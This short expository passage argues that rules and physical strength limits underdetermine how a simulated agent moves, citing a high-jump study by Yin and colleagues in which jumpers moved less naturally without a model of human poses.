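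Even a complete rulebook and a limit to human strength would not determine much of how an agent moves. The rules of the high jump do not mention the arms, and in the study by Yin and colleagues, the jumpers still moved less naturally without the model of human poses. People hold their arms as they do because of balance, habit, coaching and comfort, which officials have no reason to regulate.
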